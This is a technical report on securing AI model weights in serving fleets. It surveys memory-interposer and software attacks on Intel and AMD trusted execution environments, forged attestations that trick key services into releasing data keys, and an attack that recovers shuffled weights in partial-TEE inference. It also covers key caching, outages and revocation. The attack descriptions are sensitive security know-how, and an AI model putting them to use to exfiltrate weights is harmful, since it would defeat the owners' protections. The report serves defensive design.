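| DDRop, September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | The memory of a TDX virtual machine, and a forged measurement |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while the other two attacks interfere with memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM device behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers who built it, at KU Leuven in Belgium, had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but the fixes do not stop Battering RAM.

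DDR5 blocks the redirection trick, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) drops writes to memory instead. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On TDX, the attack switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and restored the original settings, leaving its attestation unchanged. This worked only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode blocks it, but still lets an attacker forge a measurement for their own virtual machine.

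All four attacks require physical access and control of the machine's operating system or hypervisor. Host control is within the threat model, since a TEE is supposed to protect its contents from whoever controls the host. The physical access can be brief. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes an account describing TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer who builds on TEEs, gives a figure of about 15 minutes. DDRop needs one visit to install the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

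These interposers attach to the main processor's memory. None of the four attacks read the memory packaged with an accelerator, where the weights stay while the model runs, but in NVIDIA's designs both the data key and the decrypted weights pass through the main processor's memory before they get there. A listening attack that slowly infers small secrets would be a poor way to copy a terabyte of weights, but a data key is only 32 bytes. Decrypting inside the accelerator, as the SL5 draft proposes, would keep the key out of the memory that these attacks reached.

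### How a forged attestation defeats key release

In the attested exchange, the key service trusts the measurements m and the public key pk because the hardware has signed them. An attacker who has stolen a hardware signing key can sign the approved measurements together with their own public key. The signature and measurements pass the key service's checks, so it encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it. The attacker does not need a working TEE. A fresh random number from the verifier does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign a new statement that includes it.

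The signing key can come from any machine of a type that the policy accepts, so an attacker can buy such a server and break its TEE without going near the company's nodes.

The WireTap team tested this kind of theft on Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes keep shared secrets inside SGX. They joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys, according to the forum post. Chuang and colleagues later obtained Secret's master key without forging anything. They used their interposer to read one node's private key from its TEE, then used that key to decrypt the master key. Breaking one node was enough because every validating node holds the same master key.

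In the hypothetical fleet, all nodes share one data key, so an attacker could obtain the whole model with a single forged attestation. Giving each node its own key, as in the scheme where one TEE passes the weights to the next, would not prevent this, because the existing TEE would accept the forged attestation and send the attacker the weights.

Checking the GPU's attestation does not protect against an attacker who can forge the processor's attestation. Software inside the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's evidence, and the forgery removes any reason to trust that software. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

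The attacker also needs the encrypted weight file and its wrapped key, so a company has good reason to restrict and monitor downloads of the encrypted file too.

AWS's Nitro attestations are a partial exception because AWS signs them itself, so an attacker cannot forge one with a key stolen from an Intel or AMD processor. However, according to the forum post, Nitro does not rely on memory encryption and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

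### Which other checks still help

A key service can add conditions that an attacker cannot meet with a stolen signing key alone. How much these conditions help depends on whether the attacker compromised a machine outside the fleet or inside it.

| Check | Key stolen from an outside machine | Interposer on a fleet machine |
|---|---|---|
| Approved measurements | Does not help | Does not help |
| List of known machines | Stops the attack | Does not help |
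| Network and identity limits | Stop an attacker with no access to the fleet | Do not help |
| Separate data key for each region | Still exposes the whole model | Still exposes the whole model |

Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the signing key to it. An attacker who steals the key can forge measurements but cannot change which chip the certificate identifies. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses this link to prove who manages a machine. The organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the verifier compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the attestation.

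The comparison added about 5 milliseconds per verification on TDX and SGX, and registering a machine took about 6 or 7 milliseconds. For the invented fleet's 200 starts, the extra verification time would be about one second a day. Keeping the list accurate is harder. If the company sells a retired server without removing its certificate, the buyer owns a machine that the key service still trusts.

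Intel has proposed a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a statement about its identifier. Resetting the machine's SGX identity changes the identifier and makes old endorsements useless, which helps when a server changes owners. AMD has a signing key for registered cloud providers, but Sakurai found no clear way for other organisations to use it.

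**Location.** Some systems, such as the one proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025), tie the TEE to a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai objects that getting a statement from the chip takes about 550 milliseconds, but that hardly matters to a node that spends minutes loading weights. The stronger objection is that security chips have their own vulnerabilities. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm where machines are, which would be difficult to keep up in a fleet that replaces hardware daily.

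The company can restrict key requests to those made from its private network under the serving nodes' role. This stops an attacker who has only a stolen signing key. An intruder who controls the host software on one node can bypass this restriction by sending the forged attestation through that node with the node's own credentials. The list of known machines still catches the forgery if the signing key came from outside the fleet, because the attestation's identifier belongs to a machine that is not on the list.

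Using a separate key for each region does not reduce the loss when a key leaks, because every region stores the same model. An attacker with one region's key needs only that region's file to get all the weights. Separate keys do make it easier to investigate and replace a leaked key.

A company can also compare key requests with its own records of which nodes it is starting. It would then reject an attestation that matches no planned start, even if the signature and measurements were valid. This check would not detect an interposer on a node that the company started.

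### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position and confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations.

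The weakness would be difficult to fix in any case. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Companies will keep using those processors for years, so the weakness will remain in their fleets.

The vendors' position is reasonable if someone trustworthy guards the machines. Chuang and colleagues agree that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator. The position is weaker when a company uses a TEE precisely because it does not trust the operator.

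The reply is strongest for the company's own sites, where a stranger would have to get past the guards, open a particular server and fit a device unnoticed. The remaining risk comes from people with legitimate access and from hardware altered before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues list installation by technicians or contractors and tampering in transit among the ways an interposer could get into a server. In a large fleet, technicians open machines every day, and memory modules are among the parts they replace.

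Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to be present in areas that hold the weights. They would also require enclosed double doors at the entrances, shielded racks, and tamper protection around the accelerator's processor and memory. Operators of ordinary fleets could adopt the two-person rule for repairs and inspect memory modules before installation without rebuilding their data centres.

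Guarding the company's own machines does not protect against a signing key taken from someone else's machine. The company also needs the list of known machines, so that only processors inside the guarded building can receive the data key.

Large cloud providers may guard rented sites better than the model's owner could. The forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. But the provider's staff can pass through those layers, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against them too.

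The customer also needs proof that a machine is in one of those buildings. According to the forum post, Microsoft's Azure supplies this proof in a certificate. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines did not provide it when the post appeared, although Google was reportedly working on it. Bare-metal servers from smaller hosts such as OVH also lacked such proof, so their attestations looked the same as those from a machine in "an attacker's garage". A developer that rents whole servers, as in NVIDIA's Confidential Bare-Metal arrangement, should ask the host for the processors' identifiers and keep its own list of them.

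Governments can also force a provider to cooperate, perhaps secretly. A developer might face the same demand directly from its home government, so using a domestic provider may not add much risk. Foreign regions can add more, because each is subject to another country's laws. Every node holds the whole model, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected of the fleet's four regions.

**Customer premises.** The approved list doesn't protect against a customer who wants to steal the model, because the model's owner intended the customer's machine to receive the key. The customer can open the server, fit an interposer and take as long as necessary, so NVIDIA's exclusion of physical attack matters most here. Contracts, inspections and tamper-evident seals may deter a customer with a reputation to lose. A developer that wants technical protection against a determined customer would do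 better to keep its most valuable models off those premises, at least with current hardware.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Guards and locks do not help against an attack that runs entirely in software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reroutes traffic inside an AMD processor while it sets up its protections. AMD's security processor then fails to initialise a table that controls memory access, but continues as if it had. A hostile hypervisor can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines, or forge valid attestations.

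*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the secret seed behind the key that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to sign attestations. An intruder who did this to one of the fleet's nodes could forge statements in the name of a machine on the approved list and send them from elsewhere. Checking the list would not detect this, though network limits might.

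Side channels are a slower way to get at protected data. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on AMD machines recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. TDXRay reveals which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine is using. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin classes such methods as known and out of scope, but AMD assigned SKYFALL a vulnerability number.

A host can attack a virtual machine through the information it normally provides at start-up. The forum post describes BadAML, an attack that hides a program in the tables a host uses to describe its hardware. The guest's operating system runs the program, which can then read and write private memory. Intel's TDX can include these tables in the measurements, so a key service can withhold the key when the tables are unexpected, if the operator has set this up and published approved values.

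Software attacks probably matter more than interposers to a company with well-guarded buildings, because someone who takes over a host remotely could use them on many nodes. They are also more likely to be fixable, for example by updating the firmware and refusing to release keys to machines without the update. The stolen seed may be an exception, since the attacker would still have it after an update.

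### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

Some designs avoid the need for a GPU with confidential computing by doing only a small part of the work inside a TEE and the rest on an ordinary GPU. They first disguise the weights, for example by shuffling the rows of each matrix in a secret order, so that the host can see them but supposedly cannot use them. In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu broke a common version of this design in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

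They studied a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, an earlier design. Let W be a secret weight matrix and ρ the secret shuffle. The GPU holds only the shuffled matrix ρᵀW, where ρᵀ reverses ρ. To multiply an intermediate result a by W, the TEE first adds random noise m and shuffles the sum:

sent to the GPU: (a + m)ρ

returned by the GPU: (a + m)ρ · ρᵀW = (a + m)W

computed in the TEE: (a + m)W − mW = aW

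The noise hides ρ from the host, which already has a because the GPU computed it in the previous step. This would work if m were new and completely random each time, but the TEE would then have to compute mW, which is as much work as the multiplication it was offloading, and keep the whole matrix in its protected memory.

To save time, these systems prepare a few noise vectors and their products with W in advance. They make each new m by mixing those vectors in random proportions:

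m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The mixture changes with every request, but it always lies in the same K-dimensional space, while the vectors have thousands of dimensions. If an attacker submits the same input twice, a is the same both times, so subtracting one masked vector from the other leaves (m − m′)ρ, which contains only shuffled noise. Enough of these differences reveal the whole noise space. The attacker can then separate the noise from the real data, work out ρ and put the weights back in order.

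Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. A related attack defeated Soter and TSQP, two systems that hide test calculations among real ones to catch a GPU returning false results. Soter builds its tests from only ten prepared examples, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and alter the results of the real calculations.

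The attack works even against a perfect TEE. The attacker needs only control of the host and knowledge of the design, not an interposer, side channel or software bug. The attack exploits the reuse of secret material, a mistake much like repeating a nonce in AES-GCM.

This does not rule out every way of dividing the work between the TEE and the GPU. Fresh noise would stop this attack, but Saini and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive for large models. Keeping the most sensitive layers entirely inside the TEE avoids the noise problem, but leaves the other layers readable and the GPU underused. The result is not evidence against the bridged designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, which do not rely on disguised weights.

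For a serving fleet, disguising the model with a secret shuffle is a poor substitute for keeping it encrypted until it reaches a protected accelerator. A node can erase its data key after loading the model, but the shuffle must stay in use while the model runs. In the broken design, every request reveals more about the shuffle to a hostile host.

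## What caching keys on nodes gives up

A node needs the data key only while it decrypts the weight file. *Key caching* means keeping the key afterwards so that the node can restart without another key release. The evidence on key caching comes from operating manuals, one company's reported savings and cloud providers' outage records, and most of it concerns programs that encrypt millions of small messages a day. The request limits, prices and outage records apply almost unchanged to a serving fleet, but most of the advice on limiting the damage from a stolen key does not, because a single key decrypts the whole model.

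### Where a released key can stay

| Place | Serving program restarts | Node reboots | Company reassigns the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the serving program | Lost | Lost | Lost, if the node reboots first |
| Memory of another program on the node | Survives | Lost | Lost, if the node reboots first |
| Disk | Survives | Survives | Survives until someone wipes the disk |
| Security chip | Survives | Survives, if the same software starts | Stays until someone clears the chip, but other software cannot get it out |
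| Regional broker | Survives | Survives | Survives, because it is on another machine |

The entries for memory are correct only if nothing has copied it. The operating system may have written part of it to disk, and a full snapshot of a running virtual machine includes its memory. AWS tells developers never to store plaintext data keys on disk. This is especially important for a serving node, because the same disk may also hold the encrypted weights, and someone who stole the disk after it was retired could then read the model.

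A security chip can *seal* a key by encrypting it with a secret that never leaves the chip and recording the measurement the machine must have to get the key back. After a reboot, the chip returns the key only if the current measurement matches, so a node normally has to request the key from the key service again after a software update. However, someone who starts the old software on that node can still get the key, because the chip doesn't check whether the key service's policy has changed.

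A *regional broker* keeps the key on a separate machine and gives it to nodes in its region after checking them. The nodes can then delete their copies, but the company has to notify the broker when it retires a node.

Cached keys are easy to overlook when a node is reassigned. At level 3, RAND says that machines holding weights, or information critical to the weights' security such as encryption keys, should not also run less secure applications. A node that serves the model for a week and then runs another team's tests breaks that rule if the key is still on its disk, even if the weights are gone.

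### Request limits and prices

AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) lists speed, cost and request limits as reasons to cache, but advises developers to use caching cautiously, and generally only when they cannot meet their performance goals without it.

The invented fleet would make the most requests if all 2,000 nodes restarted at once. It would make 2,000 requests with one data key for the model, or 2 million if each node had to unwrap 1,000 separate tensor keys. AWS's *Request quotas* lists default limits of 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 symmetric operations a second, depending on the region. The limit is 1,800 a second for a company that keeps its wrapping keys in its own dedicated security modules. The times below assume 500 nodes in each region and no other traffic.

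| | One data key | 1,000 tensor keys |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the whole fleet | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Requests in each region | 500 | 500,000 |
| Time at 100,000 a second | 0.005 s | 5 s |
| Time at 10,000 a second | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Time at 1,800 a second | 0.3 s | 4.6 min |
| Price for the whole fleet | Under 1 cent | About $6 |

AWS charges $0.03 per 10,000 requests after the first 20,000 each month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists the same rate for symmetric operations. At its ordinary rate, the fleet makes about 6,000 requests a month, which AWS would not charge for. Two dedicated modules cost $2,380.80 in a 31-day month, but caching would not reduce that bill because AWS charges for them by the hour.

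Quotas and prices give a fleet with one data key no reason to cache it. They give a fleet with 1,000 tensor keys only a weak reason, and that fleet could return to one request per node by wrapping its keys under a master key, as CryptoTensors does. The case for caching also weakened in July 2024, when AWS doubled its default quotas (AWS, 2024).

The quota covers everything the account does in a region, including requests that other AWS services make on the company's behalf. AWS counts requests against the account that makes them, so the company can give the fleet its own account to avoid competing with its other systems. If the company also uses server-side encryption with its own wrapping key, each file that a node downloads adds another request. For a model in 200 files, that adds 400,000 requests to a full restart.

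A quota is only a permitted rate, so it does not show how quickly an attestation service or a key broker could check evidence from 500 nodes. A company that relies on attested release would have to test this with its own software.

### What recent outages stopped

Outages are a better reason to cache keys. A node without a cached key cannot load the model when it cannot reach the key service, and large cloud providers have had several relevant failures since mid-2025.

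| Date | Provider and place | Duration | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud, worldwide | Up to about 2 h 40 min | Authorisation of requests to Google's services |
| 19–20 October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | About 14 h | Launches of new machines and, for part of the time, temporary credentials |
| 3 February 2026 | Microsoft Azure, two US regions | About 6 h | Identity tokens for machines and services |
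| 20 August 2026 | Google Cloud, Oregon | 2 h 22 min | Several services, including storage, new machines and access management |

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report on the June failure. A policy change with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed the program that checks requests. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the failure made it harder for Google to decide what authenticated users and services were allowed to do. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the October failure began with an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) and an incident report by Google Cloud (2026) describe the other two failures.

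These accounts mainly describe problems with the systems around the key service. Those problems are enough to stop key release, because a node that cannot prove its identity gets no key even if the key service is working perfectly.

AWS reports that existing machines stayed healthy throughout the October event, and BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that Google's June failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure. A serving node with its weights loaded would not have needed the data key, so it would probably have kept answering requests in either case, as long as the rest of the service did not depend on something that had failed.

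During the October outage, a key cached on a node would have helped only if that node's serving program had to restart. In one region of the invented fleet, about 29 of the 500 nodes would have failed or retired over 14 hours. The company could not have reliably launched new machines to replace them, so the region would have lost about 6% of its capacity with or without caching.

The most serious case is a region that loses power while the key service is also unreachable. A reboot empties in-memory caches, which are the most common kind, so the region could recover only with a key stored on disk, in a security chip or at a broker that still had power.

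Recovery can cause a second failure. When Google's checking program restarted in its larger regions, all the copies read from the database at once and overloaded it. In February, a surge of delayed work similarly overwhelmed Microsoft's identity service while other systems kept retrying. Engineers added capacity twice, but the backlog immediately overwhelmed it both times. The service recovered only after they removed all traffic and gradually let it back in.

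Both companies plan to control retries better. Google's report names *randomised exponential backoff*, in which a program waits longer after each failure and retries at a random moment within the wait, so that thousands of programs do not retry at once. If 500 nodes retried once a second with one data key each, they would send 500 requests a second, a twentieth of AWS's lowest regional quota for ordinary wrapping keys. With 1,000 tensor keys each, they would send 500,000 requests a second, fifty times that quota.

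Caches can also cause outages. In January 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in Sweden failed for nearly seven hours, and again two days later. Some unusually large entries slowed down a cache, and the requests it should have answered overwhelmed the system behind it. That cache held metadata rather than keys, but a key service with only enough capacity for the traffic it gets while caches are working could be overwhelmed in the same way when they empty.

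Google also plans to make its checking program *fail open*, so that requests can proceed when a check breaks down. This is reasonable for a check on customers' usage limits, but a key service that failed open would release the weights to anyone who could break the check. RAND's level 5 puts the security of the weights well above availability and forbids breaking a security rule even while the system is down.

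### AWS's limits on cached keys

The AWS Encryption SDK can cache data keys in a program's memory. AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits that the SDK enforces. When a cached key exceeds any of them, the SDK stops using it and removes it from the cache as soon as possible.

| Limit | Allowed or default value | Effect on a 1 TB weight file with one data key |
|---|---|---|
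| Age of the cached key | The developer must choose one, and AWS sets no maximum | Ends the caching, but the same key still opens the file |
| Messages encrypted | 2³² by default | The whole file can count as one message |
| Bytes encrypted | 2⁶³ − 1 by default, or about 9.2 million TB | Far above the size of the file |

These limits make sense for a stream of messages. AWS gives the example of a program that must encrypt 1,000 messages a second, but its key service can handle only 100 requests a second. The program can keep up if each data key protects ten messages. At that rate it encrypts 86.4 million messages a day, and someone who steals one key can read ten of them.

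The share of the data that a stolen key exposes is therefore:

share exposed = messages under one key ÷ all messages

This ratio is about one in 8.6 million for the message stream, but for a weight file encrypted as one message it is always 1, whatever the settings.

Lowering the byte limit to reduce how much of the model each key protects does not help either. AWS exempts the first use of each key, before it enters the cache, so even with a 10 GB limit the library would encrypt the whole terabyte model under one key. AWS also defines the message and byte limits in terms of encryption, and a serving node only decrypts. The company can divide the model among several keys only when it prepares the file.

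The age limit is more useful, though less so than for messages. AWS suggests treating it like a key rotation policy. When a key expires in a message stream, the program gets a new one, and a thief with the old key cannot read anything encrypted afterwards. When a key expires on a serving node and the node requests it again, it receives the same 32 bytes, because nobody has re-encrypted the file. Expiry therefore shortens the time an intruder has to find the key in memory, but it does not protect the weights if the intruder has already copied the key.

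### NICE Actimize's savings

The best-documented benefit of caching is lower cost. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* reports that NICE Actimize, which runs a platform for detecting financial crime, cut its key-service costs by 77%. The company processes millions of encrypted messages a day for hundreds of client organisations and encrypts each client's data under separate keys.

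NICE Actimize's problem was a *cache stampede*. Hundreds of *threads*, or parallel strands of a program, shared a cache. When a key expired, many threads requested a new one at the same moment. This produced many data keys when one would have been enough. Programs that later read the data had to unwrap all of them, which multiplied the unnecessary requests. The company's tables ended up with nearly one distinct data key for every three records.

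Its solution keeps the key service's replies in the program's memory, for an hour by default. When the program needs a key that is not in the cache, one thread requests it and the others wait for the reply. After a node restarts, the cache is empty and refills as the program makes requests.

The company did save 77%, but that is little guide to what caching would save on serving nodes. AWS says the stampede happens even with the library's ordinary cache turned on, so the saving seems to come largely from coordinating threads rather than from caching itself. AWS does not give the size of the bill. A serving fleet has no comparable bill to cut, since a full restart with tensor keys costs $6, and 77% of that is $4.62.

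AWS acknowledges that anyone who obtains a copy of memory containing plaintext keys can get the keys, and it recommends choosing a cache lifetime that balances this risk against cost. For NICE Actimize, the theft of one key exposes some of one client's records, but a model company that caches keys risks exposing its weights, which are its product, to save a few dollars.

NICE Actimize's cache also refreshes a key in the background while other threads keep using the old copy. This avoids pauses, but the old key can stay in memory past its refresh time. Operators who copied the design would have to decide what a node does when the key service refuses a refresh, since the refusal would have no effect if the node kept using its old copy.

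### The node already has the weights

A sensible objection to worrying about cached keys is that hiding them seems to protect nothing. A serving node already has the plaintext weights in memory, so an intruder who can read the key can probably read the weights too.

The objection does not hold for a node whose outgoing traffic the company limits, because the key is so much smaller than the weights that an intruder can send it out far sooner. It holds if the intruder has a fast, unmonitored connection. At 100 gigabits per second, the intruder can copy out the whole model in 80 seconds, so stealing the key instead saves very little time.

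RAND's level 3 includes an illustrative output limit of 400 KB an hour for a server on which approved researchers run their own code on the weights. RAND offers this limit as one way to keep total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. It also advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. For example, a thief might copy only four bits of each parameter, or only some parts of the model.

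| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The whole weight file | 1 TB | 285 years |
| The weights at a tenth of their size | 100 GB | 29 years |
| 1,000 tensor keys | 32 KB | 5 min |
| One data key | 32 bytes | 0.3 s |

The first figure is 1 TB divided by 400 KB, which gives 2.5 million hours.

A node that serves the public cannot work under such a strict limit. If it produces 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends out 144 MB an hour, 360 times RAND's figure. An intruder who replaced all of that output with stolen weights would still need 289 days to send a terabyte, and the average node in the invented fleet lasts ten days. Using many nodes at once would shorten this, but it would also disrupt the service and be easy to notice. The data key is much smaller, at 64 letters and digits, so an intruder could send it out in a single chatbot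 response.

The stolen key is useless without the encrypted file, so the comparison also depends on how well the company guards that file. An intruder can take the file from a backup, a retired node's disk or ordinary storage instead of the closely watched node, and can do so months before or after getting the key. Nodes already download 200 TB a day from ordinary storage, so one more download adds 0.5% to that traffic.

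The company could instead put the encrypted file behind the same output limits as the weights, which would make a cached key much less useful to an intruder. But the company would lose much of the convenience that made envelope encryption attractive.

How much security a company loses by caching keys on nodes depends mostly on its other defences. A cached key gives an intruder a way around good limits on outgoing traffic, but if the fleet has no such limits, the risk is already high and the key increases it only slightly.

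### Checks and log entries that caching skips

A node that restarts from a cached key skips the key service's checks and leaves no entry in its log.

The node's last check may be out of date. Suppose a company learns of a flaw in its processors' firmware and tells the key service to refuse nodes that have not installed the fix. A node with the key on its disk can still restart with the old firmware and load the model. AWS recommends the age limit partly to remove keys whose policies might have changed while they were cached.

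Caching also makes the key service's log less useful. AWS's *Data key caching details* suggests that developers confirm their cache is working by checking the log for less frequent requests for new data keys. On a serving node, the missing entries would be records of someone loading the model. The invented fleet's log should show about 200 releases a day without caching, each matching a node that the company meant to start. If nodes cached their keys, an employee could use a saved key to load an extra copy of the model, and nothing unusual would appear in the log.

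Even without caching, the log shows only that the key service released a key, not what happened to the key afterwards. A thief who copies the key can use it elsewhere without leaving an entry. Caching makes this worse by adding legitimate uses that also leave no entry, so nothing can be inferred from a missing entry anymore.

A node may also keep a cached key after it switches to another model and no longer has the old weights in its accelerators. The objection that the node has the weights anyway does not apply in that case, and the node can expose a model it no longer serves.

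### Ways to reduce the risk

**Erasing the key after loading.** This is the simplest remedy, and its effect is easy to estimate. The average number of nodes that hold the key at any moment is the number of starts per day multiplied by the time, in days, that each node keeps it. For 200 starts a day:

| How long a node keeps the key | Average number of nodes holding it |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes, roughly the time an efficient loader needs | 0.3 |
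| 22 minutes, as with the CryptoTensors prototype | 3 |
| 1 hour | 8 |
| The node's whole life, 10 days on average | 2,000 |

With an efficient loader, usually no node in the fleet would hold the key for an intruder to take. An intruder could force a node to reload the model and catch the key as it arrived, but the node would have to make a new request, which would appear in the log. The company could refuse that request if it didn't match a planned start.

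Erasing a key means erasing every copy of it. AES software expands a 256-bit key into fifteen 16-byte *round keys*, and the first two together are the original key. If a program overwrites its own variable but leaves the round keys in memory, the key is still there. In languages such as Java, the memory manager may also move data and leave old copies behind. Using a separate loading program that exits when finished is more reliable, because the operating system clears its memory before giving it to another program.

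The serving program can restart without the key if another program keeps the decrypted weights in the node's main memory. This copy takes a terabyte of memory for the invented fleet's model. It exposes little that the accelerators do not already hold, but more software can reach the weights if the node has no TEE.

Short key lifetimes suit programs that cannot erase the key immediately, such as one that decrypts each tensor on first use. The lifetime should start when the node receives the key and not restart with each refresh, or the key will stay on the node for as long as the node runs.

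A serving node that has loaded its weights can work without the key, so when a cached key expires, the node should erase it and keep serving. Forcing the whole fleet to stop or reload at expiry is a separate decision and much more disruptive. During the October outage, machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, could not renew their credentials. Redshift automatically tried to replace the machines, but AWS could not launch the replacements, so some clusters became unavailable. AWS finished restoring those clusters about 25 hours after the original database fault ended.

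**Sealing to hardware.** A sealed key is protected if someone steals the disk, and it lets a node reboot while the key service is down. It is not protected from an intruder who controls the approved software on a running node, because that intruder can use the chip to unseal the key. Sealing also does not meet RAND's level 4 rule, which requires the key to stay inside the TEE. It is most useful for nodes with poor connections, such as those on a customer's premises, although it would not stop a customer determined to attack the hardware.

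**Using a separate key for each region** does little to make caching safer, because any region's key still opens the whole model. Keeping copies of the company's wrapping key in several regions can help more with outages, because a node that gets no answer from its own region could ask another. That would probably have helped in October 2025, when the outage was mostly in Northern Virginia, if the node could still obtain valid credentials. It would have helped much less in June 2025, when Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds.

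A broker in each region protects better against outages if it does not depend on the services it is supposed to replace. AWS recommends a related design for message systems, the *hierarchical keyring*, which adds a *branch key* between the wrapping key and the data keys and stores it in a DynamoDB table. Programs then contact the key service far less often, but a program without a branch key in memory needs both the table and the key service. Such a table in Northern Virginia would have been unreachable for almost three hours in October 2025. NICE Actimize chose its own cache instead because it did not want to run and protect another component between its programs and their keys.

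For weights, the broker would have to hold the data key itself and check a node's attestation without calling a distant identity service. It should run inside a TEE, and the company would want at least three brokers in each region, on separate power supplies. The fleet would then have 12 long-lived copies of the key rather than 2,000, all on machines that never process public requests.

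## Revoking access when nodes come and go

A key service revokes access by refusing future requests. It cannot take back a data key it has already released or weights a node has already decrypted. This section uses cloud providers' documentation to explain what each kind of refusal does, then calculates how the effects add up in a hypothetical fleet as its nodes change. The fleet's size and replacement rate are assumed, not measured.

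A company may need to revoke the access of:

- a node that it has retired or that an intruder has taken over;
- a person or role, because an employee has left or someone has stolen credentials;
- a software version with a security hole.

Revocation may also need to make a leaked data key useless. That is harder, because a thief can use the 32-byte key without contacting the key service.

### Keys that are already out

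According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, requests to use a wrapping key fail almost immediately once the key becomes unusable, but data keys that it has already unwrapped keep working. In AWS's example, when a machine attaches an encrypted virtual disk, AWS unwraps the disk's data key and keeps it in the hardware that encrypts the disk's traffic. If the customer then makes the wrapping key unusable, the machine can still read and write to the disk. Once someone detaches the disk, the hardware drops the data key, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails.

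A serving node depends on its key even less than that disk does, because it needs no key once it has loaded the weights. If the company disabled its wrapping key, all 2,000 nodes would keep serving, but none of their replacements could start. The service would slowly shut down, with 1,800 nodes left after a day and about 957 after a week, but an intruder on a running node would be unaffected.

| Action | What it stops | What still works |
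|---|---|---|
| Removing the role from a node | New credentials for that node | Credentials it already has, until they expire, and any key or weights on it |
| Editing the key policy to refuse a role or software version | New key releases to that role or version | Every running node, and data keys already released |
| Disabling the wrapping key | All unwrapping with that key in that region | Running nodes, released data keys, and copies of the wrapping key in other regions |
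| Deleting the wrapping key | The same, permanently once the waiting period ends | Running nodes and released data keys |
| Rotating the wrapping key | Use of the old version to wrap new data keys | Unwrapping of every old data key |
| Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key | Use of the old data key on the new file | Use of the old data key on any surviving copy of the old file |
| Shutting the node down | Serving from that node, and access to the contents of its memory | Copies on its disk or elsewhere, and its permission to start again |

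If an intruder gets into a node, the company has to shut the node down and stop it from getting the data key again. If the intruder might have copied the key, the company also has to replace it.

All the nodes share one role, so if it is stolen, refusing it also stops legitimate nodes from starting. The company can create a new role for new nodes and then refuse the old one. Running nodes can keep the old role because they no longer need the key. If the switch took half an hour, about four replacement nodes would have to wait.

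Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one wrapping key. Separate wrapping keys also let the company disable one without stopping the whole fleet. The company could wrap the same data key with a different wrapping key for each region, so that disabling one would block starts only in that region.

### How long a change takes to spread

Cloud key services run on many machines, and a change reaches some of them later than others. The providers publish these times:

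| Change | Usual time | In unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a key in AWS's key service | Less than a few seconds | Several minutes |
| Disabling a key version at Google | Up to 1 minute | Several hours |
| Editing an access policy at Google | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Changing a group's membership at Google | Several minutes | Hours |

The AWS figures come from AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants* describes the same delay for a grant, which gives one identity permission to use one key.

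Google Cloud's documents give different times for how long it takes to remove a user's access. *Cloud KMS resource consistency* recommends removing access while a disabled key is still usable, and gives the time for this as seconds. *Access change propagation* gives the longer times in the table. A company should probably plan for the longer times, disable the key and remove access at the same time, and watch the log for late releases. Google also warns that removing someone from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding them, so an emergency procedure should edit the policy directly.

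Any system that keeps its own record of a key's status adds further delay. ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key* describes business software that checks customers' AWS keys every 30 minutes, so it can keep using a disabled key for up to half an hour. A regional broker that keeps the data key would have the same problem unless the company could notify it of a revocation directly.

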